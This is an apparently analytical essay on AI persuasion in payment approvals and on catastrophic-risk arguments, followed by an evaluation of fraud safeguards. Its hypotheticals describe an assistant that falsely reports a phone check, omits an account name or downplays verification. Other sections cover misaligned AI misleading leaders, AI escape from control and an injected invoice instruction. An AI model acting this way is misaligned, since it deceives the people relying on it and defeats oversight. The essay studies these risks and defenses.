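Even if the invoice were for $2 billion, variant A would fall outside California's definition as long as the fraudster was directing the AI, and OpenAI's framework would still have no category for it. Of the rules discussed here, only the European ban could plausibly apply to a loss of ordinary size.

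### Should these rules reach further?

One argument for leaving such harm to usage policies and general law is that safety frameworks exist for rare, irreversible disasters. If they also covered misdirected invoices, the people who run them would have less time to guard against weapons and cyberattacks. Courts, banks and police already deal with deception, and they can adjust as cases arise.

Persuasion is also unusually hard to restrict. People can use the same skill to mislead a clerk, raise money for a charity, or convince a patient to take a medicine. Developers can't sensibly train a model never to convince anyone, the way they can train it to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Google DeepMind describes research on severe harm from manipulation as "nascent", and a threshold that nobody knows how to measure may only give false comfort.

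The weakness of this argument is that a usage policy binds users, and the user in variant A is a criminal who will ignore it. The policy stops them only if the model refuses or the developer notices. Kowal and colleagues found that refusals vary a lot between companies. Refusals are also unlikely when the request concerns an ordinary invoice. In variant C, no user breaks a policy, and fraud law seldom covers a lie that no human intended.

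General law also depends on somebody noticing a pattern. If one popular assistant led 100,000 companies to lose $10,000 each, the total would be $1 billion, but each company would see only a payment that went wrong, and most would blame their own clerk. A regulator might not treat the losses as a single incident. The developer is in the best position to connect them but currently has no clear duty to look for such patterns.

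The case for better reporting is therefore stronger than the case for new capability thresholds, which require agreement on what level of persuasiveness is too high. A reporting rule could instead cover any confirmed case in which someone approved a payment, a code change or a medical treatment because an AI system gave them false information, regardless of the size of the loss.

Developers would object that they can't read every customer's conversations, and they shouldn't. The duty could begin when a deployer reports a case to the developer. It would still miss most instances of variant D, but it would start to show how common the other variants are. No framework or law now requires anyone to find that out.

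## Could harm by this route become catastrophic?

Safety frameworks reserve their strictest duties for catastrophes, and no recorded case of persuasion by AI comes close to one. Even Fideuram survived its loss. Those who think this kind of harm could become catastrophic make three main arguments: an AI might influence a few people with great authority, people might gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back, or many moderate harms might make one another worse.

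*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization or a permanent dictatorship would meet this definition, but a very large loss alone would not.

### Influence over a few powerful people

A deceived clerk can lose one payment, but a head of government or a military commander can authorize actions that affect millions of people. The argument from concentrated influence needs five premises:

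1. Powerful people rely on AI for advice.
2. The AI, or someone who controls it, aims for a harmful decision.
3. The advice changes what the powerful person decides.
4. Nobody else stops the decision.
5. The result is very large and hard to reverse.

Early versions of the argument were modest. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI persuasion to improve gradually and defenses to improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at telling truth from falsehood. Even a small decline in this ability could matter, because a society that reasons less well is slower to notice and solve other problems, including those that AI causes. The decline could do almost as much damage if it happened only among people who work on AI risk or those they advise. Kokotajlo labeled all this speculation and gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem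 than alignment, which is making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes argued that a stranger should not find it easy to change what someone does about important matters through brief contact, because humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them. But over a long relationship, an assistant that is right whenever its user can check may become the user's authority on questions the user can't check, and may also decide which news the user sees. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, but called the essay's estimates "very made-up". Barnes thought persuasion, considered separately from alignment, was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as standard alignment failures.

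An AI that has earned a leader's trust is therefore a more plausible danger than one that wins a single argument. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, imagines a busy politician whose AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on repairs. This time a remark by the chief of staff, a think-tank report and e-mails from voters all seem to confirm the AI's claim, but all trace back to the same AI. The Fideuram fraud followed a similar pattern, but the fraudsters had to impersonate other people to gain trust, whereas the politician's AI has a real record of good advice.

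The first premise has good support. The essay cites US defense secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 announcement that "the world's leading AI models" would very soon run on every network in the department. Having a model on the network gives commanders the chance to defer to it, though it doesn't mean that they do.

The essay assumes the second premise instead of arguing for it. It considers a deliberately pessimistic case in which AI systems try hard to convince officials of something false, cooperate with one another, and keep doing so despite training. Without that assumption, the politician's AI is a flawed but useful adviser.

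The most relevant experiment for the third premise may be one listed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In it, 108 people worked for half an hour on realistic tasks with 40,000-word documents while an AI tried to cause errors. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points, a large effect on people who had a financial incentive to do well. But they were not officials, and half an hour is too short to test trust that builds up over months.

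Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the institution. Colleagues would have to lack the power to object, get their information from the same AI, or learn of the decision too late. According to Bengio and colleagues, the danger from an AI system depends partly on how critical its surroundings are, which resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. But an AI adviser may have no permissions of its own. If a commander trusts its advice, the commander's permissions matter instead, and limits on the AI's account won't restrict them.

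Bengio and colleagues list persuasion and deception among the abilities an AI would need to escape human control. In February 2026, they concluded that current systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at a level that would make escape possible. One reason was that agents could not work reliably on long tasks. This is less reassuring now, because five months later an agent in the British test kept up a single effort for more than a day, although it still failed.

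Persuasion might also matter mainly as one step in some other disaster. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen calls an AI's influence over a person "a weak link or a critical juncture" in risks such as the theft of a model's weights. On this view, an AI may only need to persuade one person with the right access, rather than control a government. This is a much less demanding version of the third premise, though the theft that follows would be a breach.

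### Handing over decisions one at a time

People could also lose control without anyone deceiving them. In his influential 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this alone could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" if what they measure differs from what they want. The essay also describes a second failure, which does require AI systems to develop a tendency to expand their own influence, and which eventually leads to sudden breakdowns. Christiano offered these two accounts in place of the popular picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, which he rejected.

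Suppose the clerk's company lets its assistant approve small changes to suppliers' records because it makes fewer mistakes than the clerk. After a good year, the company raises the limit, and later it gives the clerk other work. Then it lets the assistant choose suppliers, scoring its choices on cost. Each step is lawful, an authorized manager takes it based on accurate information, and the company may be better off each time. A manager still signs off on the assistant's choices, but eventually nobody at the company knows enough about its suppliers to tell whether those choices are good.

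*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that even incremental progress in AI, without any hostile AI, could end in existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and government. All three serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, so both have reasons to keep them reasonably content. Those reasons weaken if AI does the work.

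According to Bales, a society might keep delegating to AI systems even if many people disliked the results, because groups that refused would lose to groups that delegated. The AI systems would also compete on behalf of their owners, and might pursue targets such as economic growth even when this harms the well-being those targets are supposed to represent. For example, a highly polluting industrial policy could raise measured output and leave people worse off.

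The argument's first steps are easy to accept because organizations already delegate work to software that does it more cheaply, and many pursue poor measures of success. It is harder to show that delegation would become irreversible. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. That is plausible for 100 billion capable systems, but a company that regrets automating its accounts department can still reverse the decision by hiring accountants.

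Reversal would be harder if people lost the necessary skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians, after three months of working with AI, became 6% worse at detecting tumors without it. The finding is worrying, but it concerns one skill that the clinicians could perhaps regain with practice. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that such losses could accumulate until they damage society as a whole.

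*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for all assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If it slowed for a decade, people would have more time to notice what they had given up. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) identifies another point where the process could stop. In its example, the catastrophe comes when people who have lost paid work to AI can't afford basic necessities. A government that made sure people could afford these necessities would prevent that outcome even if delegation continued.

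Rules against deception would not help much with gradual delegation, since the managers who approve each step may know all the relevant facts. The harm comes from the combined effect of many approvals, and no single approver is responsible for judging that effect.

### The companies' dispute over delegation

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Axios reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping humans in charge,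 without naming Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

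Amodei's distinction works well for any single decision, but much of governing consists of tasks, such as assessing a benefit claim or drafting a budget. A society could delegate each of them for the same good reasons that a passenger lets the car drive. Wang and Altman's position is also incomplete unless someone specifies what being in charge requires. An official who can't evaluate an AI's proposal can only approve it on trust or give up whatever it offers, and under competitive pressure most will probably approve it.

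### Moderate harms that make one another worse

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more damage than they would separately. Bales divides the argument for an AI polycrisis into three claims:

- **HARMS.** AI causes several distinct kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment.
- **INTERACTION.** The harms together are much worse than the sum of what each would cause alone.
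- **CATASTROPHE.** The total is large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the harms that each factor would cause alone, and *H* is the harm they cause together, INTERACTION says that

*H* ≫ *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

A limited capacity to respond can produce this effect. For example, a fraud office that can investigate 100 cases a month could handle 80 cases involving cloned voices, or 80 involving misleading shopping assistants. If both sets arrived in the same month, the office would have 160 cases and couldn't investigate 60 of them.

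Bales describes four ways that harms from AI could reduce society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Dealing with one harm uses up money and staff needed for others, as the response to Covid did in Britain's health service. Wealthy people may be protected from the damage and so have less reason to address it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

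A society weakened in these ways might let a small group take lasting control, delegate so much to AI that nobody is in charge, or fail to stop an AI that seeks power. The model makes fairly ordinary assumptions: no one dominates the world at the outset, change is slow enough for humans to follow, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions.

The HARMS claim is the easiest to support, since AI already assists fraud and other crimes. INTERACTION is plausible, but it could also work in the other direction. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. Britain's refund rules for payment fraud were a response of this kind, but harm that nobody notices can't prompt one.

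Bales sets aside AI's benefits, calls any argument for CATASTROPHE speculative, and claims only that the possibility deserves attention. That claim seems right. But many of the harms in the polycrisis model, such as cyberattacks and new weapons, don't depend on persuading anyone. The model therefore shows how authorized harm might contribute to a catastrophe, but gives little reason to think it could cause one by itself.

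### The skeptical case

A skeptic can accept all the recorded frauds and persuasion experiments and still doubt that such harm could become catastrophic. Large decisions usually need the agreement of several people, who answer to different superiors and hear different advice. Leaders are also used to advisers with an interest in the outcome. Technical experts often exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and democracies have survived this because politicians discount what they hear and ask someone else. Politicians could now also ask a rival company's AI, which might expose a lie.

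*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* rejects the skeptical view, which it summarizes as the claim that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, if clever talk were enough to take over a country, ambitious people would already be doing it routinely. Skeptics also argue that societies adapt to new tricks, unlike a computer program, which may be secure one minute and hacked the next.

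The evidence from outside the laboratory mostly supports the skeptics. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, or that it works better than what humans write. AI generates only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. Getting people to see a message often costs more than writing it. In real life, people also hear competing views and have more to lose from a wrong belief than they do in a study.

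No persuasion study has shown an AI controlling a high-stakes decision, and extrapolating from existing studies doesn't suggest that one would. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model makes it about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add only about 5.4 points.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this case, because it relies on conversations with strangers. Researchers can't tell from these what happens after an assistant has given a minister good advice for two years, or after developers train a model specifically to persuade. They also can't ethically test whether an AI could talk a commander into a disaster, so the absence of such a study is only weak evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, so people who predict a catastrophe need other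 grounds for the prediction.

Several approvals offer less protection if all the approvers consult the same AI. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents built on the same model may fail in the same way. People who rely on one model could also share its mistakes, so five officials who agree may have only one source. Biased advice is also harder to discount when the bias is unknown. A minister knows that a general will probably favor the army, but may not know how an AI's advice is biased, and the AI's developer may not know either.

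Rival AI systems are a better safeguard than *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests. The essay is right that a second AI would have to notice the lie, be willing to expose it, and reach the person being misled, who might then dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary error. But competing companies have commercial reasons to reveal one another's failures. The essay also warns that people who distrust their AI will lose out to faster competitors who trust theirs. That is a serious problem if they check everything, but they can greatly reduce it by checking only their gravest decisions.

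*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* uses historical examples to answer the efficient-market argument. Lenin, Bonaparte and Hitler gained enormous power with merely human abilities, and the essay argues that an AI could likewise wait for a crisis. These examples show that institutions can fail under strain, but all three men also used force, so they are weak evidence of what persuasion and authorized actions could achieve without it.

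The skeptics are more convincing when they doubt that an AI could take control of a leader through eloquence alone than when they doubt that gradual delegation could end in catastrophe. Several independent approvers might each have a good reason to agree to each delegation, and a rival AI might honestly recommend the same thing.

### Where the evidence stops

| Claim | Evidence | What rests on argument |
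|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted deception costs money | Recorded frauds, such as the one at Fideuram | How much of the loss the AI caused |
| AI advice changes single decisions | Experiments with fund choices, donations and diagnoses | How often it would defeat a trained approver's usual checks |
| An AI leads a powerful person into catastrophe | Plans to put leading models on the Pentagon's networks | That the AI would aim for this, succeed and meet no effective check |
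| People lose control by delegating | Growing use of AI, and a study of clinicians' declining skill | That such losses spread through society and become permanent |
| Moderate harms combine into a catastrophe | The separate harms, and the strain of Covid on health services | That the harms multiply faster than society responds |

Evidence on the last three claims could come from ordinary organizations long before any catastrophe. The argument about delegation would become much stronger if companies tried to take back decisions from AI and found they no longer could, and weaker if they managed it without much trouble. Researchers could also compare committees whose members all consult one AI with committees whose members consult different ones. If the first kind repeatedly approved mistakes that the second kind caught, a government that relies on a single AI adviser would be much more worrying.

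## Which safeguards protect people who can approve things?

Most of the safeguards that could protect an approver from a persuasive AI already exist, because companies needed them to stop older kinds of fraud. The most promising ones have the approver check facts with a source other than the AI, for example by phoning the supplier. Researchers have barely measured how well these checks work. They have studied staff training much more carefully, and it helps only a little.

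The finance clerk may approve a false bank account for any of four reasons. In variant A, a fraudster uses the AI. In B, an assistant with a cost target plays down the need to phone. In C, the assistant reports a phone check that never happened. In D, it leaves out the account holder's name.

| Safeguard | Variants it helps against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phoning the supplier on a known number | All four, if someone makes the call | Cases and professional opinion |
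| Matching the account name | All four, if the names differ | Wide use and a survey, but no measured effect on fraud |
| A second approver | All four, if that person has separate information | Cases and arithmetic |
| A waiting period | Mostly A | No separate measurement |
| A spending limit | All four, but only by capping the loss | No measurement |
| Bank warnings with an easy way to cancel | Mostly A | A randomized experiment with a large effect |
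| Staff training | Mostly A | Randomized trials with small or no benefits |

### Phoning the supplier

In January 2026, the Association for Financial Professionals, a US body for corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 people who manage their organizations' money. They rated phoning an authorized contact at the company to be paid, on a number from official records, as the best control against business email compromise (AFP, 2026). 63% called it "very effective", compared with 42% for training. These ratings are opinions, and a finance manager can't easily tell how many frauds a control has missed. But the ratings are plausible, because a call works even if the clerk suspects nothing.

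Since 94% of the organizations already used such calls, the usual problem is probably that staff skip them or make them badly. In one case from the survey, staff confirmed new bank details by phoning the number in the fraudster's e-mail. The company avoided a loss only because its system recorded the details wrongly and a later wire bounced. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes teams that confirmed a request by replying in the e-mail thread it came from, which doesn't help if the fraudster controls the mailbox.

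An incoming call is not a second channel either. In another of AFP's cases, a fraudster called from what appeared to be the bank's number, and the company discovered the fraud by contacting the bank itself. Voice cloning makes it more important for the approver to place the call, because an AI that can imitate a supplier still can't easily answer a call to the supplier's number. Sometimes the approver can check in person, as in a case from AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) where someone received an urgent payment request that appeared to come from their boss, who was sitting next to them.

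In variant C, if the clerk believes the assistant, they will think the call has been made, so the payment software should refuse the change until it finds a matching entry in the phone records. Other kinds of approval need a different independent check. For a code change, the check might be to run the code in a sealed environment, as the student did in the British test before the maintainer refused the change.

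### Matching the name to the account

Some banks can check whether a payee's name and account number belong together, which the clerk would otherwise have to ask about. Under the European Union's system, in force since October 2025, the payer's bank checks this with the payee's bank. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the answer is a match, a close match, no match, or that verification isn't possible. For a close match, the payer also sees the payee's real name.

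This supplies the fact missing in variant D and also helps in variants B and C, where a colleague copied the account number from the wrong supplier's file. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026) explains that the check is meant for cases where a fraudster keeps a name the payer knows but changes the account number. The check would not have helped Fiona Philipp, who knew the names of the companies she was paying.

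Its effect on fraud is unclear. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* calls the British version a success and says banks run over two million checks a day, but gives no estimate of the fraud prevented. Frontier Economics left the system out of its evaluation of the UK's refund rules. The largest banks introduced it from 2020 onward, covering about 90% of transactions, but consumers still lost £460 million to authorized push payment fraud in 2023.

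In Latvia, 68% of people surveyed had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent incorrect transfers. That is about a third of the people surveyed, which seems too many to be mostly fraud, so the check probably catches a lot of typing errors.

Payee verification also raises false alarms. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists trading names, names cut short by length limits, and accounts held on behalf of others as causes of mismatches. A clerk who has seen many harmless mismatches will readily believe an AI assistant that explains one away. Requiring a phone call for every mismatch on a new account would be safer.

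### The arithmetic of a second approver

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a risky transaction alone. In the clerk's case, a colleague enters the new account, but the clerk both approves it and pays the invoice, so deceiving the clerk is enough.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one approver to accept a false account. If a second approver judges the request independently, the chance that both accept is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But the second approver may read the same AI-written brief and know that a colleague has already agreed. If that person follows a persuaded colleague 70% of the time, the chance becomes 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. In general,

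P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

The independent approver removes 80% of the risk, and the one who shares the brief removes 30%. Adding more approvers who share the brief is a poor remedy, because if each follows the others 70% of the time, the company needs six approvers to get the risk below 4% (0.2 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 3.4%).

The same formula works for a phone call. Suppose a call to the supplier exposes a false account 95% of the time.

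| Second check | Chance it fails after the first approver is persuaded | Chance a false account gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% |
| Colleague who reads the same brief | 70% | 14% |
| Phone call that staff skip 30% of the time | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Independent colleague | 20% | 4% |
| Phone call that staff always make | 5% | 1% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them in a finance department. Their ranking matters more than their exact values. A second check helps most when it uses its own source of information, and even a good check loses most of its value if people often skip it.

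A company can show the second approver the bank's name check and the supplier's file but not the assistant's summary, and have both approvers record their decisions before they talk. If a second AI does the review, it should also get its facts from the original records, because it could otherwise repeat a mistake in the summary.

The cases fit this reasoning. The back office that stopped the wire at the New York investment bank had not heard the impostors. Criminals with access to a supplier's mailbox sent fake invoices to one company in AFP's survey, and the invoices went through "all approval steps". Each step presumably checked that the invoices looked normal, and they did. Just over half of the survey's respondents rated senior sign-off on large payments "very effective", but at Fideuram the fraudsters had deceived the senior person.

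### Waiting periods and spending limits

A delay gives people time to notice a problem and makes false urgency less effective. Frontier Economics found that British banks had added payment delays, better monitoring and specialist staff who call customers to "break the spell" of a scam, partly because the banks now had to reimburse victims. One firm that added several such controls, including holds on risky payments, said its losses were about half what it had forecast. This is weak evidence that the holds work, because the firm made the forecast itself and nobody measured the effect of the holds separately.

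Preventing a fraudulent payment is worth more than trying to recover it afterward. Banks that had sent fraudulent payments recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. One company in AFP's cases sent $150,000 to a false supplier and got back $915.

But waiting does little if nothing happens in the meantime. Philipp made her two payments three days apart and remained convinced, because the fraudster was still talking to her. In variants B, C and D, the assistant will give the same advice the next day. A company could make the delay useful by automatically notifying the supplier, at its old contact details, that someone has asked to change its account. The supplier, who knows whether the request is real, then has a day or two to object. This idea is untested.

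A spending limit can cap losses, but it doesn't make anyone harder to persuade. It has to apply to total spending, because an agent that may pay up to $1,000 at a time could still lose $40,000 overnight by paying forty false $1,000 invoices. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop it after five. Even a daily limit allows large losses if nobody notices for months.

### Warnings with a way out

The best evidence on any of these safeguards comes from an online experiment with a simulated banking app. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (2023), Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca gave UK adults three payment requests each: an invoice for a kitchen, a laptop for sale online, and a tax bill. One request was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned money for making the genuine payments and avoiding the fraudulent one, and 8,958 completed all three tasks.

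| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Made genuine payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings, plus buttons to cancel or postpone | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments, plus the buttons | 4% | 50% |

Adding messages about how much money the customer could lose reduced fraudulent payments by only 18%, to about 18% of participants. The messages had no significant effect when the fraud came third, perhaps because people were no longer attentive. The buttons still worked then, and only 1% of participants who got both targeted warnings and buttons fell for the fraud.

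The buttons may help people who already have doubts but find it awkward to stop. This makes them most useful in variant A, where a caller is pressing the victim to hurry. They are less likely to help a clerk who trusts the assistant and has no doubts. The fraudulent requests in the experiment also contained visible clues, whereas the assistant in variant D leaves out the most important one.

The most effective version still stopped about one in eight of the genuine payments that people would otherwise have made (7 ÷ 57). That would be a serious problem outside an experiment, where far fewer than one in three requests are fraudulent. If the same proportion held in a million payments with 100 frauds among them, the app would stop about 80 frauds and block or delay more than 120,000 genuine payments. The number of genuine payments affected would probably be lower, since Akesson and colleagues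 had told participants to expect fraud, which may have made them unusually suspicious. But the calculation supports the advice in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* to direct warnings at higher-risk payments.

Banks' own figures don't count the legitimate payments that scam warnings stop. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that, over two months, National Australia Bank customers abandoned payments worth 48.5 million Australian dollars after seeing a warning. We can't tell how many of those payments were scams or, without a comparison group, how many customers would have stopped anyway.

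### What training achieves

Many companies send their staff simulated phishing e-mails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) tested this over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The study randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

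Trained employees failed phishing tests 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, and those who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The choice of e-mail mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a fake password reset and 31% on a fake change to the vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to how many clicked on the vacation e-mail. If AI helps criminals write e-mails that tempting, the damage could easily outweigh the benefit of training.

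One reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were later 19% less likely to fail, but this may be because more careful people were more likely to finish.

Earlier randomized trials of phishing training that Ho and colleagues review were no more encouraging. Caputo and colleagues found no significant benefit. Lain and colleagues studied 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that trained staff did worse than untrained staff. In a later, smaller study, Lain's group found a slight benefit, but e-mails that only warned of consequences for failing a test worked just as well, so training may help mainly by reminding people.

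The best evidence for training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reports a 52% fall in susceptibility to phishing over six to eight months of continuous practice. The study acknowledges that it did not fully rule out other explanations, and about a quarter of staff were on leave in any given week during part of the year. It also found that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing attempts, so training may help most in someone's first weeks.

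The design of training pages may also matter. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked in one campaign were about twice as likely to click in the next as people who had not (20% against 9%), but most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. Clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that asked people to report suspicious emails, or appealed to emotion, largely removed this effect, while pages that marked up the clues in the email made it slightly worse. Hydari and colleagues conclude that click-prone employees need continuing attention and technical protection.

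All these studies measure clicks on links, which are a different mistake from approving a payment on an assistant's advice. The clues that phishing courses teach, such as an odd sender or a strange link, are absent when the advice comes from the company's own software. Such training therefore offers little protection against variants B, C and D. Teaching clerks to phone the supplier would be more useful than teaching them to detect persuasion.

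### Limits on the AI

Deployers and developers can also restrict what the AI does.

| Limit | Variants it may help against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, slower messages | B, and perhaps C and D | An experiment on policy debates |
| Disclosure of whose interest the AI serves | B | An experiment that found no detectable benefit |
| A source for every claim | C | Untested |
| A fixed list of facts that every summary must show | D, and C if software fills it in | Untested |
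| Narrow permissions for agents that pay | All four, when the agent itself pays | Sound in principle, but no measured effect on losses |

Limiting an AI to human length and speed reduced its persuasiveness to about that of coached debaters, so a clerk would still be dealing with a skilled advocate. The limit may also help less with brief advice about an invoice, which can mislead in a few words.

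Telling people that their bank would profit from their choice did not detectably protect them from the bank's chatbot. Disclosure can't help in variant C, where the assistant has no outside interest to disclose.

Requiring sources should expose an invented phone check, because there would be no call record to cite. Software has to verify the citation, though, since a clerk may trust a claim more just because it has a link. A fixed list of details to display works better in variant D, where every claim would have a genuine source. If the approval screen always shows the account holder's name, taken from the bank and not from the model, the assistant can't leave it out.

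Narrow permissions are the strongest limit on an agent that pays without asking anyone. If the bank's software lets the agent pay only saved accounts, an instruction hidden in an invoice can't make it pay a new one. This works only if the agent can't edit the saved accounts and the payment software enforces the limit, because an attacker might override a limit written in the agent's instructions. The agent could still persuade a clerk to save a fraudulent account, so the clerk's approval needs an independent check.

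None of these limits applies to a fraudster who runs a separate AI. In variant B, they also depend on the deployer's goodwill, and a bank that profits from a misleading chatbot has little reason to slow it down.

### The cost of checking

A company that changes 1,000 suppliers' accounts a year and spends 15 minutes on a call about each change would use 250 hours of staff time. That seems cheap compared with one large fraud, but the company couldn't afford to make the same check on every invoice. Delays can also hurt honest suppliers who need the money. Frontier Economics found that Britain's stronger controls had added some friction, mainly for riskier payments, but it found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses.

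Adding too many checks can make them less effective. Someone who approves fifty genuine requests a day will start approving by habit, and two approvers may each assume the other has looked closely. This is another reason to reserve the strictest checks for a few unusual events, such as a change to a supplier's bank account.

Limits on an AI's persuasiveness also weaken its good advice. In Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, a chatbot that promoted the better fund raised correct choices by 23 points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered them by 30. If *g* is the share of advice that is good, people choose better on average with the chatbot when 23*g* > 30(1 − *g*), or when *g* is above about 57%. Most AI office assistants probably give good advice much more often than that, so a company would lose a lot by silencing them. It makes more sense to let the assistant advise freely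 and separately verify the few decisions where one mistake would do great damage.

### Omissions and slow delegation

Variant D is hard to guard against because a reviewer can confirm every sentence and still not notice that an important fact is missing. The remedy is to decide in advance which facts an approver must see. This is easy for a bank account, where the holder's name clearly matters, but much harder for a minister reading a summary of a proposed law or a physician reading a summary of a patient's history, because nobody can list beforehand every fact that might change the decision. The best check is probably to have a second person work from the original documents, though this takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

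Gradual, lawful delegation is even harder to guard against, because each of these safeguards checks one decision at a time. If a company has a good reason to raise the limit on what its assistant may approve, a second approver with separate sources would agree, a phone call would confirm the facts, and a waiting period would pass without incident. Spending limits wouldn't help either, because the decision is whether to raise them.

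A company could give each delegated power an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for renewing it. It could also have staff work without AI for a few days each year and compare the results, to check whether they can still do the work themselves. Both measures are untested, and managers will be tempted to drop them because they look like a waste of money in a year when the assistant works well.
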